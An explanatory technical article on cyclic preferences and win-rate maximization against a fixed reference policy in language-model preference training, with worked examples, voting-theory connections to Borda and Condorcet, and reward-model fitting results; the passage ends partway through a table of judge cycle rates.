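# Maximizing win rate against a fixed opponent when preferences are cyclic

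## Cyclic preferences and the win rate between two policies

Developers often measure a large language model by its win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its responses to another model's responses to the same prompts. Several training methods adjust a model to maximize its win rate against one fixed opponent, often an earlier version of itself. If every response had a quality score, and a judge's choice depended only on the difference between two scores, the choice of opponent would not matter, because the response with the top score would do best against all of them. But preferences can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, with a majority preferring response A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model with the highest win rate is then only the best against the opponent it trained against, and some other model may beat it. The theory behind this comes mostly from the study of voting and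 from game theory.

### Responses, policies and the preference matrix

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt and samples one of them. This probability distribution is the model's policy, usually written π. "Always answer A" is also a policy, with all its probability on A. A real model has a separate distribution for each prompt, and developers average their results over many prompts, but one prompt with three possible responses is enough for the argument here.

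For any two responses y and z, let P(y beats z) be the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to z. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), like much of the work in this area, collects these probabilities in a preference matrix P, with one row and one column for each response. The judge has to pick one of the two, so P(y beats z) + P(z beats y) = 1. Setting z equal to y gives 1/2 on the diagonal, since a judge who sees the same response twice can only choose at random.

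Take three responses A, B and C with the following probabilities that the row response beats the column response:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. This pattern is called a cycle, and a preference that contains one is intransitive.

Comparing two models means comparing two policies, and for that one averages over the matrix twice, once for each model's random draw. The win rate of a policy π against a policy ν, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define it, is

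W(π, ν) = Σ_y Σ_z π(y) ν(z) P(y beats z).

Suppose one model answers A or B with equal probability and another answers B or C with equal probability. The four possible pairings are equally likely, and the first model wins with probability 2/3 for A against B, 1/3 for A against C, 1/2 for B against B and 2/3 for B against C. The average is 13/24, so the first model's win rate is about 54%. The second model's is about 46%, because W(π, ν) + W(ν, π) = 1 for policies, just as the two win probabilities sum to 1 for single responses.

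Every policy has a win rate of exactly 50% against itself, whatever the matrix contains. Setting ν = π in the last equation makes both terms equal, so each is 1/2. The same result can be checked pair by pair. Suppose a policy μ plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 against a copy of itself. The two draws coincide with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and the judge then tosses a coin. In the other 54% of cases the draws differ, but each pairing, such as "A against B", comes up exactly as often as its reverse, and the two win probabilities add up to 1, so these cases also average 50%. This is why 50% is the baseline for win rates, and why a developer who trains a model against its own starting version looks for a figure above it.

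This averaging is not specific to language. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) uses the same double sum to define the strength of one weighted group of competitors against another, and gives examples from law, biology and economics.

### A cycle from three consistent groups

One might suspect that a cycle needs confused judges. It does not. Suppose that annotators, the people whom developers pay to compare responses, fall into three groups of equal size, and that each annotator holds a perfectly consistent ranking of the three responses:

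| Ranking, best to worst | Share | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | 1/3 | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | 1/3 | yes | no | yes |

Each of the three right-hand columns holds two yeses and one no, so two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, as in the matrix above. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses this population as its standard example. The example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the paradox in 1785 (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*). No annotator has a cyclic preference. The majority vote is cyclic because a different pair of groups forms the majority in each comparison.

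The groups need not be equal. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general version, in which a share α1 of annotators ranks A over B over C, a share α2 ranks B over C over A, and a share α3 ranks C over A over B. Only the α2 group puts B above A, so the others supply A's votes, and likewise round the circle:

- P(A beats B) = α1 + α3 = 1 − α2
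- P(B beats C) = α1 + α2 = 1 − α3
- P(C beats A) = α2 + α3 = 1 − α1

All three exceed 1/2, and the preferences form a cycle, exactly when every share is below 1/2. If one group has a share above 1/2, it outvotes the other two combined, so its favourite beats both other responses. If α1 is 0.6, A beats C with probability 0.6 and B with probability at least 0.6. A response that wins all its head-to-head comparisons is a Condorcet winner.

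A cycle can also arise when each annotator has a strong view on only one pair. Munos and colleagues describe three equal groups, each of which cares about a different pair of responses and is indifferent about the other two pairs. On any given pair, one group votes as a bloc and the other two split evenly, so the bloc's choice gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of the votes. The three groups' strong preferences form a circle, which produces the same 2/3 cycle.

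### Why the margin stops at two thirds

That both constructions arrive at 2/3 is no coincidence. Consider a single annotator with a consistent ranking and the three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". The annotator can agree with two of them at most, since agreeing with all three would place A above itself. Each annotator therefore contributes at most 2 to the total count of agreements, and the population average cannot be higher than what its members contribute:

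P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2.

The weakest link in a cycle can never be stronger than 2/3, so if the three probabilities are equal, none can exceed 2/3. One link can be stronger if others are weaker. With α1 = α3 = 0.45 and α2 = 0.1, A beats B with probability 0.9, while the other two links drop to 0.55.

The three-group population always reaches the limit, because its probabilities add up to 3 − (α1 + α2 + α3) = 2. Real populations will usually fall short of it because some annotators hold one of the other three possible rankings (B, A, C; C, B, A; and A, C, B), each of which agrees with only one of the three statements. A cycle in this direction needs a sum above 3/2, so it is possible only if more than half of the annotators hold one of the three rankings in the table. The running example reaches the limit, so it is the strongest evenly balanced cycle that consistent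 annotators can produce.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, write the limit as P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1. Replacing P(A beats C) with 1 − P(C beats A) gives the inequality above. The limit applies to a group of judges with fixed rankings, and also to a single judge whose ranking changes over time but is consistent at each moment. Psychologists use it to test whether individuals choose in this second way. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the test to people who chose repeatedly between pairs drawn from five items.

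The 2/3 limit does not cover a judge whose preferences are inconsistent at a single moment. For example, a judge might rate responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity and always pick the response that is better on two of the three. If the three criteria rank the responses as the three groups of annotators did, this judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A every time, so the three win rates sum to 3. Klimenko lists the use of several criteria at once among the conditions that produce intransitivity. Automated judges may also have intransitive preferences. Song and colleagues gave 20 language models choices between gambles and found substantial violations of transitivity in many of them. This result does not establish how language models behave when they grade text, but there is no reason to assume that the 2/3 limit holds for a matrix that a language model has filled in.

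### The matrix as a game

Munos and colleagues treat the preference matrix as the payoff table of a game. Each of two players chooses a policy, each policy produces one response, and a judge picks the better response. A player's payoff is the win rate of their policy against the other player's. The two payoffs add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Neither player has a built-in advantage, since both choose from the same responses under the same matrix. With the numbers above, the game is rock-paper-scissors, except that the stronger move in each pairing wins only two times out of three. The second player stands for any model that a judge might compare with the first.

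Neither player may see the other's response before answering. Pásztor and colleagues study a game without this rule, in which one policy commits to a response and another reads it and then replies. In the running example, the replying player would answer A with C, B with A and C with B, and would win 2/3 of the time against any policy. A player who knows only the opponent's probabilities cannot always do as well. Against an opponent that always answers A, the player can still win 2/3 of the time by always answering C. But against an opponent that answers A or B with equal probability, C wins 1/2 of the time, B wins 5/12 and A wins 7/12, so the best win rate is about 58%. Randomizing can thus limit how often an opponent wins, and some policies, called minimax policies, have a win rate of at least 50% against every opponent.

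Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, set up the same game for reinforcement learning in general, where the judge compares whole sequences of actions. They use this game because there is no optimal policy in the usual sense when preferences do not come from an underlying score.

### Where the matrix comes from, and why developers fix the opponent

The most direct way to estimate P is to ask people. With three responses, that means comparing three pairs, with enough judges to estimate each probability. A real prompt has more possible responses than anyone could list, so developers instead use a model that can estimate any entry of P on request.

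A trained preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. Munos and colleagues propose starting with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then fitting it to human choices by supervised learning. Because the model takes both responses as input, it can represent a cycle. The more common reward model scores each response separately, and no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. For one set of experiments, Pásztor and colleagues estimated their preference function from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues with human ratings.

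Using a language model as the judge with no further training takes fewer resources. Song and colleagues present the model with two options labelled 1 and 2, take the probabilities it assigns to each label as the first token of its answer, and rescale them to add up to 1. If the judge favours whichever response comes first, the estimates for "y against z" and "z against y" will not add up to 1, and the matrix identity fails. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging restores the identity, although the average can hide how much the judge's estimates changed with the order.

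Developers usually compare a model with one fixed reference policy, written μ. One obvious reason is that this takes fewer evaluations. Pásztor and colleagues trained models with one method, Nash-MD-PG, using a grid of 45 combinations of settings. Scoring 45 models against one opponent takes 45 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair would take 990. They selected their models by win rate over the small base model from which all of them started, even though they were studying preferences that may be cyclic.

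A fixed opponent also has advantages in training. Pásztor and colleagues note that an opponent that changes while the model learns can hinder convergence. Some methods learn only from offline data, meaning comparisons that already exist, and Munos and colleagues describe one of them, Identity Preference Optimization, as optimizing the preference probability against a fixed opponent. If the judges' choices depend on score differences in a known way, using a fixed opponent loses no accuracy. How often an output beats the fixed one then reveals how far apart their scores are, so one column of the matrix is enough to reconstruct the others. Wang and colleagues use this in a procedure that compares new outputs with a single fixed one and asks for human judgments only when its current estimates of the reward disagree. In the running example, one column is not enough. The column for B shows that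 A beats B two times in three and C beats B one time in three, which would suggest that A is much better than C, yet C beats A.

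## Why the winning response depends on the fixed opponent

In most games a player has to choose a policy without knowing the opponent's. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), a doctoral thesis on game-playing programs, gives an example with two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the opponent replies, while the other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. Which move is better depends on how likely the opponent is to find that reply. A developer who trains against a fixed reference μ doesn't have this uncertainty, having chosen μ. A short calculation then gives the best policy and shows how it changes with μ.

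### One number for each response

Since μ does not change during training, one can first do the sum over the reference's draws in W(π, μ). For each response y, let

W(y) = Σ_z μ(z) P(y beats z).

This is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. The policy π does not appear in it, so each response has one number, whatever the model does. The model's win rate is then

W(π, μ) = Σ_y π(y) W(y),

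which is the average of these numbers, weighted by how often the model gives each response.

An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Let W* be the largest W(y). The amount by which a policy falls short of W* is

W* − W(π, μ) = Σ_y π(y) (W* − W(y)).

No term in this sum is negative, so the shortfall is zero only if the policy puts no probability on any response whose W(y) is below W*. Always giving the response with the highest W(y) is therefore a best response to μ. Mixing several responses never does better, and it does equally well only if all of them have W(y) = W*.

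Randomizing protects against an opponent that adapts, but the model gains nothing from it against a fixed reference. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses the same fact in its proofs, where the strongest opponent of any given policy is always a single response. One of the paper's algorithms also scores each response by W(y), its average win probability against the current opponent, but it replaces the opponent and recomputes the scores after every step.

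The argument relies only on the win rate being an average over the model's own draws, so it also holds for some variants of the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, call the fixed opponent the anchor and consider variants that apply an increasing function, such as the log-odds, to each probability before averaging. A single response is still optimal for each variant, but the optimal response can differ between variants. Zhang and Ranganath note that different anchors also generally lead to different optimal solutions.

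With many prompts, the argument applies to each prompt separately. It assumes that the model can learn any policy. In practice, developers usually add a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the reference and prevents it from always giving the same response to a prompt.

### The best response in the running example

With the reference μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where the three numbers are the probabilities of A, B and C, the sums are:

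- W(A) = 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 53.3%
- W(B) = 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 41.7%
- W(C) = 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 55.0%

Always answering C wins 55% of the time against this reference, and no policy does better. But B beats C 66.7% of the time, even though B has the lowest win rate of the three against the reference.

The reference answers A in 60% of cases, so C, which beats A, does well, and B, which loses to A, does badly. C loses to B, but the reference answers B in only 30% of cases, so C's wins over A outweigh those losses. W(B) and W(C) are averages over the reference's draws, so they don't show how B and C would do against each other.

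Now let the reference give A and B with their probabilities swapped, μ = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and leave the judges' preferences as they are:

| | μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | μ = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| W(A) | 53.3% | **58.3%** |
| W(B) | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| W(C) | **55.0%** | 45.0% |

A is now the best response and C is the worst. In a direct comparison C still beats A two times in three.

Training can go in a circle if a developer uses each finished model as the reference for the next one. Suppose the first round produces a model that always answers C. The best response to that model is B, the best response to B is A, and the best response to A is C. Each new model beats the one before it 66.7% of the time, but after three more rounds the developer is back at the first model.

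### Which references favour which response

Every link of the cycle in the running example has probability 2/3, so

W(y) = 1/2 × μ(y) + 2/3 × μ(the response y beats) + 1/3 × μ(the response that beats y).

The three shares add up to 1. Half of each share therefore adds up to 1/2, and what remains is

W(y) = 1/2 + [μ(the response y beats) − μ(the response that beats y)] / 6.

For C this gives 1/2 + (0.6 − 0.3)/6 = 55%, as before. The formula no longer depends on how often the reference itself gives y.

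Subtracting these expressions from each other gives a simple rule for each pair of responses, which depends only on how often the reference gives the third:

- W(A) − W(C) = (μ(B) − 1/3) / 2
- W(C) − W(B) = (μ(A) − 1/3) / 2
- W(B) − W(A) = (μ(C) − 1/3) / 2

A is ahead of C exactly when the reference gives B more than a third of the time, and likewise round the cycle. Two of these conditions decide the winner:

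| Best response | Condition on the reference | Response that beats it two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| C | μ(A) above 1/3, μ(B) below 1/3 | B |
| A | μ(B) above 1/3, μ(C) below 1/3 | C |
| B | μ(C) above 1/3, μ(A) below 1/3 | A |

The possible references form a triangle. Its corners are the references that always answer A, always B and always C, and its centre is the balanced reference, which gives each response a third of the time. The conditions in the table divide the triangle into three regions of equal size and shape that meet at the centre. C is best in the region around "always A", A in the region around "always B", and B in the region around "always C". The border between the C and A regions is a straight line from the centre to the point on the triangle's edge where the reference answers A two thirds of the time and B one third.

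Near the corners, the best response is whatever beats the reference's most common answer, but this isn't true everywhere. The reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is close to the border, because its share of B is 0.30 and the border is at 1/3. Moving five percentage points from A to B changes the reference to (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). A then has the highest win rate, 54.2%, ahead of C at 53.3%, even though A is still the reference's most common answer.

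Whichever region the reference is in, some opponent beats the best response 66.7% of the time. The trained policy's exploitability, meaning how far above 50% an opponent's win rate can get, is therefore the same whatever μ the developer chose.

### The jump near balance

A reference close to the centre of the triangle, μ = (0.343, 0.323, 0.333), answers A one percentage point more than a third of the time and B one point less. The formula gives W(C) = 1/2 + 0.02/6, or about 50.3%, and 49.8% for both A and B. The best response is still to answer C every time, even though C loses to B two times in three.

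Moving from the reference to its best response is a poor trade for the developer. The developer gains 0.3 percentage points against one opponent, but another opponent beats the new model 66.7% of the time, while no opponent can beat the reference more than 50.3% of the time.

If the reference moves by two more points, to (0.333, 0.343, 0.323), the best response switches from always C to always A. This happens even though the W(y) values change by less than a percentage point, because the best response depends only on which value is largest. The closer the reference is to the centre, the smaller the change needed to cause a switch.

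Measurement error alone can also change which response appears to win. Suppose the developer estimates W(A) and W(C) from separate sets of judgments. With the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the two differ by 1.7 points, and the developer needs about 7,200 judgments for each response before that gap is twice its standard error. With the nearly balanced reference, the gap is half a point, and reaching the same ratio takes about 80,000 judgments for each. With fewer judgments, chance will often decide which response the developer trains the model to give.

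A small change in the judges can change the winning response, just as a small change in the reference can. Munos and colleagues show this with a population of three groups, each of which cares about only one of the three pairs. If the groups are exactly equal in size and the reference is balanced, the responses tie. If the group that cares about C against A is slightly smaller than the others, A becomes the best response, and if it is slightly larger, C does. The minimax policy for the same population changes gradually. When that group is one percentage point below a third, the policy chooses A and C about 33.8% of the time each and B about 32.3%. Munos and colleagues see this gradual change as an advantage and consider the minimax policy a better match for a population that disagrees.

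The advantage does not extend to every close call. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider just two responses, one of which slightly more than half of the population prefers. The minimax policy then always gives the more popular response, as reward maximization does, and both switch abruptly when the majority changes. Two responses cannot form a cycle, and the cycle makes the minimax policy mix responses in the example of Munos and colleagues.

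No fixed reference makes the balanced mixture the only optimal policy. If the reference is exactly balanced, W(y) = 1/2 for all three responses, so every policy wins 50% of the time and always answering A is as good as the mixture. Against an unbalanced reference, the mixture still wins exactly 50%, because the three differences in the formula for W(y) sum to zero and the average of W(A), W(B) and W(C) is therefore always 1/2. The best response to an unbalanced reference wins more than that, so the mixture is not optimal.

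That is a limitation, because in a cycle the developer may want the mixture. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, observes that when no response beats all the others, the question becomes which randomized target to choose rather than which response should win. Maximizing against a fixed opponent still selects a single winner. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, expect that in a tied cycle, randomness in training would give one option a slightly higher reward, and the model would then favour it although it is no better than the others.

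### The win rate as a Borda score

W(y) closely resembles a candidate's score under the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. A candidate's average points per voter equal the sum of its probabilities of beating each rival. If the reference gives m responses with equal probability, then W(y) equals (average points + 1/2)/m, where the 1/2 comes from comparing y with itself. W(y) and Borda points then rank the responses identically. For any other reference, W(y) is a weighted Borda score, in which the reference determines how much each rival counts.

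Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which the choice of rivals decides the winner. Two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and the preferences contain no cycle. But red wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green. This corresponds to win rates of 63.3% for red and 56.7% for blue against a reference that gives each colour a third of the time.

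If the reference gives red and blue half the time each and never gives green, blue's win rate is 55% and red's is 45%, even though the five people's preferences between red and blue are the same as before. Red benefits when the reference includes green because all five prefer red to green, whereas only three prefer blue to green. A best response can therefore lose head-to-head to another response even without a cycle, if the reference contains enough of a weak rival that one candidate beats by a wide margin.

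### Reward models rank by the same score

Many developers never choose an opponent explicitly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model's scores r(y) to human comparisons and then train the language model to get high scores. They usually connect scores to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that y beats z is e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z)), which depends only on r(y) − r(z).

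Munos and colleagues proved what happens when the scores have to fit preferences that do not have this form. Suppose both responses in every comparison come from a policy μ, and there are enough comparisons to ignore sampling error. At the best fit, a small change to any one score cannot improve the fit further. The effect of a small change to r(y) on the fit is

μ(y) × [W(y) − the average win probability against μ that the scores predict for y],

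so at the best fit the bracket has to be zero. The scores reproduce each response's average win rate against μ exactly. That average increases with r(y), by the same function for every response, so a response with a higher W(y) always has a higher score. The response with the highest reward is the best response to the policy that produced the comparison data.

For the running example with μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), solving these equations gives scores of about 0 for B, 0.48 for A and 0.54 for C. These scores imply that C beats B 63% of the time, but B actually beats C 67% of the time. The fit can make this error because only 6% of all pairs compare B with C, while 36% compare A with B, 12% compare A with C, and 46% pair a response with itself. With the swapped reference (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), A gets the highest score instead. Munos and colleagues show that whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent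 the preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on the distribution of the responses that annotators compared.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already proved the corresponding result for pairs drawn uniformly at random. They studied data from many annotators with different preferences, where the reward model is not told which annotator made each comparison. With unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any score to any response, and a small penalty on large scores, the learned scores rank the responses exactly by Borda count. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, showed more precisely that with a penalty of strength λ, a response's actual average win rate equals the average win rate predicted from the scores plus λ r(y).

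Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the result in a small simulation where each response was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, all annotators valued a response at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half valued it at twice its number and half at zero, so the average value kept rising steadily. The Borda score, however, drops from about 0.9 just below the threshold to 0.45 just above it, because half of the annotators now prefer nearly everything else. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score, not the average value.

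The theorem assumes ideal conditions, but real comparison data are limited, the pairs rarely come from a uniform distribution, and a neural network cannot fit every possible set of scores. Even so, the result is now widely accepted in the field. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the Borda count as the voting rule that preference learning most notably implements, even where its designers intended to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences. Kim and colleagues add that RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the response with the highest Borda score, so it produces a single response, like direct maximization of the win rate.

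### Near-copies of a rival

Voting theorists have long known that adding a near-copy of an existing candidate can change the winner of a Borda count. A rule whose winner stays the same is independent of clones, a property Tideman introduced in 1987. Maximizing W(y) lacks this property when the copies are added to the reference.

Suppose the reference draws with equal probability from a pool of ten texts, of which six are versions of A, three are versions of B and one is C. The best response to this reference, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), is C. Adding one more paraphrase of B to the pool raises the probability of B to 4/11, which is above 1/3, so the best response becomes A, with a win rate of 54.5% compared with 53.0% for C. This happens even though the paraphrase adds no new content and the judges' preferences stay the same. Adding the paraphrase only to the model's possible responses would not have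 changed any win rate, because W(y) compares y only with texts in the reference pool.

Developers can easily run into this problem because language models write many of the responses that annotators compare, and a model tends to produce the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust to such near-copies. They then tested this on a single prompt, using language models both to write the answers and to annotate them. They fitted reward models to two datasets, one of which contained additional near-copies. The near-copies changed the standard reward model's scores significantly more than the scores from an alternative method they propose. This agrees with the theory, though one prompt is a small test.

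Their alternative gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the data. This addresses the problem with copies but does not resolve a cycle. If all versions of A counted as one response, and likewise for B and C, the reference in the running example would be balanced, and all three responses would tie at 50%.

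## Which preferences make the opponent matter, and how common they are

In the running example, every fixed reference has a best response that some opponent beats two times in three. Many other preference matrices avoid this problem because the same response is best against every reference. Studies of how often the problem arises usually count cycles, which is a poor test because the best response can depend on the reference even without a cycle, and can be the same for every reference when there is one.

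### When one response is best against every reference

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, so P(y beats z) depends only on r(y) − r(z) and rises with it. Let y\* be the response with the highest score. Then y\* beats any rival z at least as often as any other response y does. W(y) averages these probabilities over z, so y\* has the highest W whatever the reference is. Zhang and Ranganath state this as a proposition. It also covers variants of the win rate that first apply an increasing function to each probability, so all these variants have the same optimal solution for every reference.

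In the log-odds variant, the log-odds of y beating z equal r(y) − r(z), so a policy's average log-odds against a reference equal its own average score minus the reference's average score. Changing the reference changes only the subtracted average.

Bradley-Terry is a demanding assumption because it determines the size of every win from the others. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, one response beats a second with probability 0.6 and the second beats a third with probability 0.7, which forces the first to beat the third with probability 0.778. Few real preferences will fit that exactly, but the argument only needs one row of the preference matrix to be at least as large as every other row in each column. This condition is also necessary. If y\* is best against every reference, it is best against the reference that always answers z, so no response beats z more often than y\* does. In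 particular, y\* beats any response y at least as often as y beats itself, which is half the time. So only a response that no other response beats more than half the time can be best against every reference.

A condition called strong stochastic transitivity guarantees such a row. It says that for any three responses x, y and z,

if P(x beats y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y beats z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x beats z) ≥ max{P(x beats y), P(y beats z)}.

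In other words, a response's advantage over the bottom of a chain is at least as large as each advantage along the way. The proof takes three steps:

1. The condition makes "wins at least half the time" a transitive relation, so among finitely many responses some y\* wins at least half the time against all the others.
2. Take any y and z. If P(y beats z) is at most 1/2, then P(y\* beats z) is at least as large, because it is at least 1/2.
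3. If P(y beats z) is above 1/2, apply the condition to the chain y\*, y, z. It gives P(y\* beats z) ≥ P(y beats z).

So y\* has the largest entry in every column and is a best response to every reference.

Bradley-Terry satisfies this condition, and so do many other models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that it holds whenever each item has one score and the chooser adds independent noise to both scores, drawn from the same distribution of any shape, and picks the larger sum. Judges who differ only in how accurately they read a single scale of quality therefore cannot make the reference matter.

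### Preferences without a cycle

If strong stochastic transitivity fails, the reference can matter even though the majority's preferences form a perfectly good ranking. Take three new responses, X, Y and Z, with these probabilities that the row response beats the column response:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| **Y** | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| **Z** | 45% | 10% | 50% |

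X beats both Y and Z, and Y beats Z, so there is no cycle and X is the Condorcet winner. These preferences can arise from annotators who each have a consistent ranking. Suppose that, out of twenty annotators, ten rank X over Y over Z, seven rank Y over Z over X, two rank Z over X over Y, and one ranks Y over X over Z. Then twelve prefer X to Y, eleven prefer X to Z, and eighteen prefer Y to Z.

Against the reference μ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), X wins 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.44 = 55% of the time and Y wins 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.72 = 81%. A developer who maximizes the win rate against this reference gets a model that always answers Y, and X beats that model 60% of the time. Y's win rate exceeds X's by 0.45 × μ(Z) − 0.1, so Y is the best response whenever the reference answers Z more than two ninths of the time. This includes a reference that gives the three answers equally often, against which Y wins 60% of the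 time and X wins 55%.

The five people who ranked red, green and blue earlier were a case of the same kind. In the current example, X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity would require X to beat Z at least 90% of the time, but X beats Z only 55% of the time.

Splitting the preference matrix into a transitive part and a cyclic part shows how far it is from a single scale. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, credit Balduzzi and colleagues with a decomposition of this kind for games between learning agents. For three responses X, Y and Z, each entry becomes a margin, P(y beats z) − 1/2, and s(y) is the average of the margins in y's row. The differences s(y) − s(z) are the transitive part. The remainder is the cyclic part, which is the same number c for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, where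 c is a third of the sum of those three margins.

If c is zero, then W(y) − W(z) = s(y) − s(z) for every reference, so the reference cannot matter. In the running example, all the scores s are zero and c is 1/6, or 16.7 percentage points, so the preferences are entirely cyclic. For X, Y and Z, the scores are 0.05, 0.10 and −0.15, and c is 0.15. The cyclic part is almost as large as in the running example, but there is no cycle because the transitive part puts X 20 points ahead of Z and the cyclic part reduces that lead by only 15, to 5. The transitive part alone ranks Y first. If we split log-odds instead of margins in the same way, a Bradley-Terry matrix has no cyclic part.

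Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can represent a set of majority preferences if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. Here, representing the preferences means giving the higher score to the majority's choice in every pair. In this example, any scores that rank X above Y above Z do that. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that fitting a reward model will produce such scores. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons drawn from μ doesn't, because the fit ranks responses by W(y) and puts Y on top.

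### Cycles below a Condorcet winner

Preferences can also contain a cycle without the choice of reference mattering. Suppose the running example has a fourth response D that beats A, B and C 70% of the time each. A, B and C still form a cycle, but no other response beats any of them more than 66.7% of the time, and none wins more than 30% against D, so D is the best response to every reference.

With a smaller lead, D does not always have the highest win rate. If D beats each of the others only 60% of the time, it is still the Condorcet winner, but against a reference that always answers A, C wins 66.7% and D wins 60%. For references that never answer D, W(C) = 1/2 + (μ(A) − μ(B))/6, as before, which exceeds D's 60% once the reference answers A more than 60 percentage points more often than B. Against the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), C wins only 55%, so the developer gets D.

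If every response loses to some other response, the preferences must contain a cycle, because moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it eventually returns to a response already visited when there are finitely many. With four or more responses, preferences can also contain a cycle when one response, the Condorcet winner, beats all the others. If a coin flip decides each pair, three responses contain a cycle 25% of the time and lack a Condorcet winner equally often. Four responses contain a cycle 62.5% of the time but lack a Condorcet winner only 50% of the time. For seven responses, the figures are 99.8% and 89%.

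### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues replace the coins with annotators, each of whom holds a strict ranking of n responses. In what they call the Luce model, every response has a positive weight, and each annotator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights are equal, all rankings are equally likely, which is a standard assumption in voting theory.

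Liu and colleagues prove that, for any panel of at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle somewhere in the majority preferences approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses, n, grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero much more slowly. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, it falls like n^(−1/2) for three annotators and like n^(−1) for any even number, apart from logarithmic factors. With three annotators, a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner only about ten times less likely. Liu and colleagues stress that the result holds even if one response has a clearly larger weight than the rest.

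These results are about the majority vote of a small panel. When an annotator first picks either y or z, the pick is y with probability w(y) / (w(y) + w(z)), where w is the weight. A randomly drawn annotator therefore prefers y to z with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, so the preference matrix of the whole population has no cycle, and one response is best against every reference. The cycles arise by chance because the panel has only a few annotators. The cycles are real if those annotators are the only judges who matter, but if the panel stands in for a larger population, they are sampling error, and more annotators would remove them wherever the weights differ.

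The bounded weights also limit the theorem. On a prompt with one correct answer and many wrong ones, almost every annotator would put the correct answer first, and no model with bounded weights describes that well when n is large. The theorem better fits open-ended prompts, where many responses are about equally good.

### How often judges' choices form a cycle

To measure cycles, researchers usually take three responses to one prompt, ask a judge which response is better in each of the three pairs, and check whether the choices form a cycle. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, which is the natural baseline for the rates below.

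Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three language models as judges of answers to questions that need several sentences of explanation. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several responses each, and varied the order in which the judge saw the responses. Xu and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model. For each of four trios of models, they compared the three models' outputs on each instruction, asked the judge about every pair in both orders, and averaged its probabilities.

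| Dataset | What counts as a violation | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA-HP-1M | a cycle among three answers | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| | | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |
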